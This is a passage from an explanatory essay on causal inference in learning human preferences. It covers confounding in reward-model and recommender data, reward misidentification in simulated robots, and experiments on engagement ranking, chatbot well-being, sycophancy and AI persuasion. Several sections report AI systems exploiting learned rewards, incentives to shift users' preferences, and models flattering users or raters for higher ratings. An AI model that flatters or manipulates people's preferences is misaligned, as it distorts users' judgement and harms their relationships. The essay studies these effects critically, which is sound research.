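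To get from preferences to rewards, the learner needs a model of how people choose. If they choose like a Boltzmann-noisy judge with β = 1, and a share p of them prefer y, then

R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 73% of people prefer response y to another response, its reward is higher by 1. The data don't show whether the two rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, and the learner could add a different number to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction. The scores can therefore rank two recipes written for the same prompt, but they can't show whether someone values a good recipe more than a good poem.

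Averages can also hide disagreement. If 90% of experts and 10% of an equal number of non-experts prefer an answer full of jargon, then 50% prefer it overall and the inferred difference in reward is 0, although hardly anyone is indifferent.

### Qualities that rarely come apart

No dataset contains every possible text, so overlap never holds literally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the weaker assumption that a limited number of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, determine the reward, and that every combination of these features occurs in the data. The learner can then predict preferences about a new text from texts with the same features. These have to include features of the prompt, because the best length for a summary may be wrong for a story.

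Some combinations are rare, however. Complete answers are seldom short, for example. To see how much this matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores language models' answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They computed which answer was better from the reward

¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

The researchers then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. The sets differed in how strongly an answer's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in instruction-following. The reward models received only the texts and the resulting preferences. The researchers tested the models on new comparisons of the same kind and on shifted ones, where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

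| Correlation in training | Accuracy on comparisons of the same kind | Accuracy on shifted comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

If one answer is better on both qualities, people will prefer it however they weigh the two, so only comparisons where each answer is better on one quality provide information about the weights. If the qualities have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of ρ, these comparisons make up ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of the total, which is half when ρ = 0 and 14% when ρ = 0.9.

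The shifted comparisons seem to be harder, since accuracy on them is lower even without any correlation. But raising the correlation to 0.9 lowers accuracy by another 6.7 points on these comparisons and by only 1.7 points on familiar ones, so the problem would barely show up in an ordinary test. The problem is also realistic, because the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. More data would eventually solve it because the correlation is never perfect, whereas more data of the same kind would not help with the red and blue boxes.

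### People who judge answers to their own questions

Companies often collect preferences from users who type a question, read two answers and pick one. The users' aims and knowledge are confounders because they affect both what users ask and how they judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also like detailed, technical answers.

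Suppose that 90% of experts but only 20% of other people prefer the more technical of two answers about drug interactions. If experts ask 90% of such questions, 83% of the preferences in the data will be for the technical answer. In a population where 10% are experts, only 27% would prefer it. The 83% is correct for the people who currently ask these questions, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to add the chatbot to a pharmacy's website.

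If the data record who is an expert, the learner can estimate preferences separately for each group. But this requires overlap within each group, so non-experts must sometimes judge answers to the questions that experts ask.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in two parts. In one part, people asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, and the dataset labels the less harmful one as preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for how people with the opposite aim would have judged each comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the labeller's aim matched the type of prompt. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons and trained three kinds of reward model:

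- The *base* model receives the labeller's aim as an extra input.
- The *multihead* model computes one representation of the text and uses it to calculate a separate score for each aim.
- The *adversarial* model is a multihead model with an additional penalty if another network can predict the labeller's aim from the representation. The penalty encourages it to discard clues about the type of prompt that don't affect the reward.

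The table gives their accuracy on new comparisons where the aim did not match the prompt.

| Share of training data where aim and prompt match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt always matched in training, as they do in the original dataset, every model scored below 55% on these comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The same models scored 64% to 68% on comparisons where aim and prompt matched. The adversarial model was the best of the three whenever the training data contained some mismatches and the worst when it contained none, so a better design can't replace overlap in the data, though it can make good use of a little. With 20% mismatches, the adversarial model improved about three-quarters as much as it did with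 50%.

This experiment was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the models were given each labeller's aim, which companies usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from their past use of the system. They also recommend assigning prompts at random and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, both of which are interventions. They point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so data from several environments might replace some of these steps.

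### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

An early systematic study of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), used simulated robots. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between behaviours, using a known reward function to decide which was better. They then trained robots to maximise either the learned reward or the true one.

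| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot almost always brought the spoon towards the person's mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the direction instead of the closeness, so the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The problem was the learned reward rather than poor optimisation of it, since the reward model gave the robot's behaviour an average score of 277 and gave the behaviour that was best under the true reward only 124.

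Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the robot's joints, greatly improved the results in the reaching task. But someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant. Changes that increased test accuracy sometimes made the robot's behaviour worse, so test accuracy is not a reliable guide.

More recent methods try to supply the missing causal information. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which qualities matter in an answer, then have it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality. They also pair existing answers with an unrelated question and label them equally good, which teaches the reward model to ignore features such as length when neither answer is relevant. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. Developers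 don't have to list the irrelevant features, but they do have to rely on the language model to identify what people value.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts. One part has to predict people's preferences from as little information as possible, and training discourages the other part from predicting them. Compared with a standard reward model, this method raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 83.0% to 85.6% in mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% in dialogue.

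The improvement was larger when the researchers planted a false clue by adding an agreeable opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In tests where the phrase was equally common in both, the false clue lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue by 11.4 points for the standard model but only 1.7 points for the new one. This is encouraging, but the method still learns what matters from the same preferences. If a false clue predicted those preferences perfectly, nothing in the training objective would discourage the model from relying on it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods for discovering causal features need further assumptions to identify them.

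Hwang and colleagues get the extra information from the reasons people give for their preferences, such as "the cube is larger". Their method represents the reason as a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. It splits each clip's representation into a part along this direction and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the preference. In the version that worked best on the cubes, the remainder has to give both clips about the same score.

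They tested the method on tasks where a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the models ranked the correct clip higher in the picking task after the swap.

| Training data | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| Picking task, no reasons | 54% |
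| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 82% |

Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, and the reasons were always correct. Real people may leave out what mattered to them or be wrong about it.

### Confounding in recommendation logs

Recommender systems should be less vulnerable to confounding, since a company can record everything its system uses to choose a recommendation. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies create the problem anyway by ignoring some of what they recorded.

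Suppose half of a shop's visitors are campers. Campers click on tents 40% of the time, other visitors click on them 2% of the time, and everyone clicks on novels 25% of the time. The shop's system uses data on who camps to decide what to show, so 90% of the visitors who see tents are campers. In the log, the click rate for tents is therefore about 36%. If the shop then uses the log to build a simpler system that ignores camping, the new system will rank tents above novels and recommend them to everyone. Only 21% of visitors will click, compared with the 25% who would have clicked on novels.

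The correct calculation is called *adjustment*. If c is a click, a is a recommendation, x₁ is what the new system will know about a visitor, and x₂ is what it will ignore, then

P(c | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(c | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | x₁),

where the sum runs over the possible values of x₂. For tents, this gives ½ × 40% + ½ × 2% = 21%, so the shop should recommend novels. If the old system had never used x₂, the simple average would have been correct and nobody would have needed the formula. This makes the mistake easy to miss, because a method can work for months and then fail after someone adds a feature to the system and removes it again.

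In simulations by Merkov and colleagues, the problem disappeared after a day if the system learned only from the previous day's log. But when two systems ran side by side in an *A/B test* and learned from a shared log, the problem lasted for the whole test. Training each system on its own log solved the problem but left each with less data.

Companies also want to learn from what people find for themselves, but they may never have recorded the confounder in those cases. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) gives the example of socio-economic status, which can affect both the items people encounter and how they respond to them. An earlier method, *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018), uses the films each person chose to watch to estimate a substitute for the missing confounders, then adjusts for it when predicting ratings. This can work only if people's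 viewing histories contain enough information about those confounders.

### Imitating an expert who sees more

A system could avoid inferring rewards by copying someone who already acts well. But copying can fail if that person knows something the system doesn't. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a drone that films cars on a motorway. The film shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers use to decide whether to accelerate.

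In their simplified version, the right action depends on the tail light of the car in front, and the driver always gets it right. But at any given speed and distance, the light is on half the time, so her choices look like coin tosses in the drone's film. A system that copies the probabilities perfectly will be right only half the time, and no other policy based on the film could do better, however much film there was.

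Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance *imitable* if the learner can calculate, from the data and a diagram of what affects what, a policy that is certain to match it. They prove that performance is imitable if and only if some of the information available to the learner satisfies their *π-backdoor criterion*. This criterion requires that, once the learner takes that information into account, the expert's action and her reward are connected only through the action's effects.

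The film fails this test because the tail light affects both the driver's action and whether that action is right. If the light affected the result only through her action, the system could safely copy her, because her reactions to the light would be harmless noise. When the test fails, imitation is sometimes still possible because of the exact probabilities in the data, but the diagram alone can't show this.

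Being able to imitate an expert is different from knowing the effects of her actions. A learner with the same information as the expert can match her without ever learning what she values. But if the expert has extra information about when to take each action, a learner may be unable to match her even after learning what every action does.

Inferring the driver's reward function doesn't avoid the problem either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example in which the car in front slows down, which affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars. If the learner can't observe the slowdown, standard inverse reinforcement learning may produce a policy that performs worse than the driver, even though the reward in the example simply increases with distance.

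### When an intervention is unnecessary

The shop could correct its mistake because it had recorded who camps. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods for cases where the confounder was not recorded. One is *front-door adjustment*, which uses a recorded variable that lies between the action and its result.

This could solve the problem of the walking diary. Suppose the woman's phone also records whether she got plenty of daylight, which happens on 90% of days with a walk and 10% of days without one. Suppose too that walks can affect her day only through daylight, and that free time affects her daylight only by making her more likely to walk. The two worlds that produced identical diaries would then produce different records.

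| | Walks cause good days | Free time causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Good days when she walked and got daylight | 87.5% | 80% |
| Good days when she walked but got little daylight | 12.5% | 80% |
| Good days when she didn't walk but got daylight | 87.5% | 20% |
| Good days when she didn't walk and got little daylight | 12.5% | 20% |

If m is the amount of daylight, the assistant can calculate

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ P(m | x) Σ P(Y = 1 | m, x′) P(x′),

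where the first sum runs over m and the second over x′, which says whether she actually walked. The answer for a daily walk is 80% in the first world and 50% in the second, as it should be. Nobody had to make her walk. But if she also likes to sit in the garden on free days, the second assumption is false and the calculation may give the wrong answer.

Another option is to use a *proxy*, a recorded variable that carries some information about the confounder, such as the number of appointments in the woman's calendar. A proxy can identify the effect exactly under strong assumptions, but gives only a range under weaker ones.

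An *instrument* is something that changes the action but is unrelated to the confounders and affects the result only through the action. A coin toss in an experiment is an instrument. Ordinary events sometimes supply one too, which is called a *natural experiment*. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses earlier parts of an expert's behaviour as instruments when the expert sees more than the learner and unseen noise also affects the data. Its method outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks.

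Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used natural experiments to estimate how many page visits Amazon's recommendations cause. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks exaggerates the effect. Sharma and colleagues looked for products that suddenly attracted many more visitors while direct visits to a product recommended on their pages stayed the same. They attributed the extra clicks on the recommendation to the recommender.

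Suppose 1,000 extra visitors to the gloves' page produce 30 extra clicks on the hat. If 1,000 ordinary visitors produce 120 clicks, about 90 would have happened without the recommendation. Sharma and colleagues used the browsing records of 2.1 million people to estimate that at least 75% of the clicks on this type of recommendation would probably have happened anyway. They note that this agrees well with an experiment on another shopping site, where people were randomly assigned to see recommendations or not.

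The method depends on the sudden interest being confined to one product. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, viewers may have become interested in his older books too, and some would have found them without a recommendation. Finding that direct visits to the older books stayed the same makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suitable events are also uncommon. Sharma and colleagues found them for just over 4,000 of the 1.38 million products in their data, and they warn against assuming the results apply to other products.

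## How an AI system's own actions change people

The natural experiments on Amazon worked because customers had already seen the recommendations and some had clicked on them. When a company releases a new kind of system, no records of its effects exist yet. Those effects may include changes in what people choose, believe and value, so a system that acts on what it has learned about someone's preferences can make that information outdated.

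Suppose a video app shows a woman ten videos a day, of which one to three are angry political ones. Given a choice between an angry video and a calm one, she picks the angry one 30% of the time. That figure has stayed the same for years, on days with one angry video and on days with three. The company is now considering a new recommender that would show her seven angry ones a day.

Let θ stand for her preferences, represented here by her probability of picking the angry video, and let θ₅ be its value five weeks after the change. The company wants to know

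P(θ₅ | do(A = new recommender)).

Its logs cover only the old recommender, so the overlap condition fails completely. Two models of the woman fit the logs equally well. In one, she acquires a taste for angry videos, and each one beyond three a day raises her probability of picking them by 1 percentage point a week. In the other, she tires of them, and each extra one lowers that probability by the same amount.

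| Angry videos per day | Chance she picks one if she acquires the taste | Chance she picks one if she grows tired |
|---|---|---|
| One to three, as in the logs | 30% | 30% |
| Seven, after one week | 34% | 26% |
| Seven, after five weeks | 50% | 10% |

Assuming that seven videos will make no difference because three made none is extrapolation, and the company can't test it with its logs. If the company assumes only that each extra video can shift her preferences by at most 1 point a week, it can conclude that θ₅ will be between 10% and 50%. A one-week trial on similar users, with a comparison group on the old recommender, could distinguish 34% from 26%. Predicting the fifth week from the first would still require an assumption about whether the change continues at the same speed.

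### Whose preferences count

Suppose the trial shows that she would acquire the taste. She might object to this now and be glad of it later, so the company still has to decide which of her views to go by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. They replace the usual single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's *cognitive state*. This includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges events. An action can change her cognitive state as well as her situation, with probabilities

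τ(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. Before the change, he would want the system never to show him any, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, but afterward he would want it always to show them.

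To say which policy is best, a designer has to choose the θ that judges each step in the total

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

If the designer uses the preferences Bob has at each moment, θₜ, the system will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do something close to this, since each click reflects what the user wants when he clicks.

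If the designer scores the system by Bob's final preferences, its incentive to convert him is even stronger. The converted Bob judges the whole sequence, including the step that converted him, so the system benefits from the conversion immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, where raters judge an answer after reading it and a model can earn higher ratings by persuading or flattering them.

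Using Bob's initial preferences, θ₀, protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will win him back against his current wishes. Using initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone in a way they later regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

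Carroll and colleagues examine five other rules and find problems with all of them.

| Rule for judging the system's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people change for the better beyond what would have happened anyway, and it may still push someone like Derek into poetry |
| Use current preferences, but forbid any effect on how preferences develop | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
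| Use current preferences and look only one step ahead | The system may choose clickbait, which pleases the user now and disappoints her later |
| Use preferences that someone has picked out as the correct ones | Someone has to pick them, and acting on them may still lead the person away from them |
| Require that the system do at least as well as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have | In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes |

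Planning over a shorter period can remove the reason for some kinds of influence, but it can also hide the harms of others. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that maximises reward, as judged by a person's preferences at each moment, will permanently switch those preferences to a new set if it can, if the new set would allow a higher average reward in the long run, and if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the woman with the video app gets a reward of 3 a day from it, and a month of videos she hates, at −20 a day, would turn her into someone who gets 5 a day. The month lowers her total reward by 23 × 30 = 690, which the system recovers at 2 a day over the next 345 days. A system that plans a year and a half ahead would therefore put her through that month, while one that plans six months ahead would not.

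### Missing facts and missing judgements

An experiment could help the company in the video example find out what its recommender will do to people, but more data would not solve the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe. They assume that the designer already knows every reward function a person could have and exactly how each action would change it, yet none of their eight rules is acceptable in every case.

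They also point out that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the story changes. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the system offers piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and comes to love. The rewards and transition probabilities could be identical, but many people would now want the system to influence him.

The two stories do seem to differ in their facts, because conspiracy theories are usually false and piano lessons deceive nobody. A richer model could record whether an influence works through false beliefs. But data can't establish that deception should count against an influence, or how much it should count if the deceived person ends up happier. Asking Bob whether he wants to change doesn't settle this either, since his answer depends on when the system asks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences about one's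 own preferences, and suggest adding a way to do so.

The causal facts still matter because they determine whether the company has to choose between the woman's present and future preferences. It doesn't have to if the new recommender leaves her preferences unchanged, or if all the preferences she could acquire favour the same policy. Several experiments have tested whether systems already in use change people's preferences.

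### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gives people what they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

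The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political group's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
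| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Randomised tests at Twitter had already found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. A learner that measured value by time spent would infer that people prefer that ranking. By their own ratings, the participants barely preferred it overall and liked its political tweets less.

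Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, after seeing the engagement ranking. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies choose rankings that bring people back. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger. But it also contained fewer tweets from the other political side and just as much hostility towards that side, so what people say they want is not an ideal target either.

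These results concern reactions to single tweets and don't show that anyone's views changed permanently. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The reactions may fade, or rankings may affect people mainly by rewarding certain posts, which changes what everyone writes. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect this second effect, because everyone still reads posts written for the existing ranking. Its results may therefore differ from what would happen if everyone got the new system.

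The exact figures apply to Twitter's ranking in early 2023 and to a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. The gap between engagement and stated preference could easily appear in other systems that learn from engagement, but researchers would have to measure its size in each one.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of the same question, one based on logs and the other on an experiment. The log study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues), used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. Someone with only the logs might conclude that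 talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed all 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Everyone was to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. When people were assigned to voice or text instead of choosing, the difference between the two in the logs did not reappear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) even found the most emotional cues among the text users. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. That wish is a confounder, like free time in the walking diary.

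The logs also showed a small group of heavy users whose conversations became more emotional over the months. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives caused the change.

The experiment's results on well-being are less definite. Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those with text. The differences were between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. But the voices also made people use the chatbot for longer. Average daily use was 4.4 minutes with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing people with equal usage can therefore bring confounding back in. Someone who spends six minutes a day on text is an unusually keen text user, but six minutes is typical for the engaging voice, so the people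 being compared may differ in ways that the random assignment was meant to balance.

Heavy users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more, so the experiment doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness.

The four-week study by Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly during the study, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, and a group without a chatbot would have been the closest equivalent. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one but did not clearly lead users to express more themselves.

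The finding that certain people choose voice could well hold for newer chatbots. The small effects on well-being are less likely to carry over, because they come from one company's model, two voice settings and about five minutes of use a day. More than half of the people recruited did not finish, which could bias the comparisons if people in different groups left for different reasons.

### Flattery

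A chatbot can change how people judge their own behaviour by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most observers thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows how sycophancy changed their answers on 7-point scales.

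| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a mechanical tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with advice said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source made a significant difference to these effects. Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9–15% better and were more willing to use the system again. A developer that learned from ratings or return visits would therefore reward the behaviour that had changed people's judgement.

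Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. They had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70, or 0.20 standard deviations). If satisfaction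 follows a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

Several other expected changes did not appear. People in the sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as those in the neutral group, showed about as much intellectual humility, and were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people did rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to an agreeable model, so that effect may depend on the conversation or wear off quickly.

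Short-term preferences again predicted these effects poorly. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best or was easy to talk to. A record of their choices would not have shown the later drop in social satisfaction.

Newer models may flatter people more or less than the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested, so the 49% figure could soon be out of date. The finding about how flattery affects people will probably hold for longer, because the researchers instructed the models to flatter instead of relying on their usual behavior. But the chatbots in the three-week study kept no memory of earlier conversations. A system that remembers its users could affect them differently, and the experiment can't show in which direction.

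### Warnings and persuasion

Warning people that a chatbot is likely to flatter them may not reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot's moral integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and their view of its objectivity by 0.11. It had no significant effect on their belief that they were in the right (−0.08) or their willingness to repair the relationship (+0.06).

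The experiment can't rule out a useful effect, because the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. The banner clearly changed what people said about the chatbot more than it changed the chatbot's influence on them. People also felt just as understood with the banner, and feeling understood may be how flattery works.

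Warnings seem to work better against open attempts to persuade than against sycophancy. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before a chatbot tried to change their views, offered some protection. The topic may not explain the difference, because Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which warnings failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident about politics. People may find arguments easier to resist because they can recognise them, whereas they enjoy being agreed with.

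AI persuasion can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had changed people's attitudes by 10 percentage points or more. Its experiments measured behaviour too, such as donating a bonus payment or doing a clicking task to raise money, and found sizable effects.

These results may go out of date faster than those on flattery, because persuading someone depends on how good the system is at arguing. Each new model is an action that earlier participants never experienced, so overlap fails again. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying a system's features separately, in the hope of predicting a new system's effect from its features. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its access to personal data and which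 of eight rhetorical strategies it used. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to models from four companies. Such designs make extrapolation more reasonable if a new model combines familiar features, but not if it can do something none of the tested models could.

A precise estimate of how far a chatbot moves people's opinions doesn't show whether the change is for the better. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging the change by comparing it with opinion changes in deliberative polls, where people learn about an issue and discuss it with one another. An experiment can measure how closely the two sets of changes match, but a close match shouldn't reassure someone who thinks the polls themselves push people in the wrong direction.

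## What the same person would have chosen otherwise

Experiments on flattery and persuasion compare groups, so they don't show what a chatbot did to any one participant. A woman who came away from a sycophantic chatbot convinced that she was right might have been just as convinced after talking to a critical one. Nobody can find out by giving her the critical chatbot now, because she has already had the first conversation.

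Many questions about values require comparing what a person did in one situation with what she would have done in another, but she can't be in both. For example, did advice change a woman's mind, or would she have made the same choice anyway? Did it leave her worse off? Would she have endorsed her choice if she had known more? These questions belong to the highest of Pearl's three levels, imagining, and experiments often narrow the answers without settling them.

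### Sixty per cent with a recommendation, forty without

Suppose a banking app recommends a savings account to a randomly chosen half of its users. Of those who see the recommendation, 60% open the account, compared with 40% of the rest. What share of users would open the account only if it were recommended to them?

There are four types of user, and very different mixtures of them would produce the same experimental results.

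| | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the account either way | 40% | 0% |
| Open it in neither case | 40% | 0% |
| Open it only with the recommendation | 20% | 60% |
| Open it only without the recommendation | 0% | 40% |
| Total who open it with the recommendation | 60% | 60% |
| Total who open it without the recommendation | 40% | 40% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far such mixtures can differ. Let X = 1 if a user sees the recommendation and Y = 1 if she opens the account. The share who open it only with the recommendation is at least

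max[0, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))]

and at most

min[P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0))].

The share of users who open the account only with the recommendation is at least 60% − 40% = 20%, because at most 40% would open it either way. It is at most 60%, because these users must belong both to the 60% who open the account with the recommendation and to the 60% who don't open it without. The share who open it only without the recommendation is always 20 points smaller, so it lies between 0% and 40%. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions or another kind of data, so a larger experiment would not help.

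A user who saw the recommendation and opened the account might ask whether she would have opened it anyway. The probability that she would not have is called the *probability of necessity*. Here it is the share of users who would open the account only with the recommendation, divided by the 60% who open it with the recommendation, so it lies between 33% and 100%. Courts face the same question when they decide whether a chemical caused someone's illness, and they have often required that exposure more than double the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. The recommendation raises the rate by a factor of only 1.5, so we can't conclude from these rates that it probably changed her mind.

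### Assuming that nobody reacts in reverse

The range shrinks to one value if we assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the recommendation never deters anyone from opening the account. Only the first mixture is then possible, so exactly 20% of users open the account because of the recommendation, and the probability of necessity is one third.

The monotonicity assumption may be false, because some people distrust anything a bank recommends. The experiment can't show whether such people exist, because both mixtures give 60% and 40%. By itself, it could refute monotonicity only if the recommendation lowered the overall rate.

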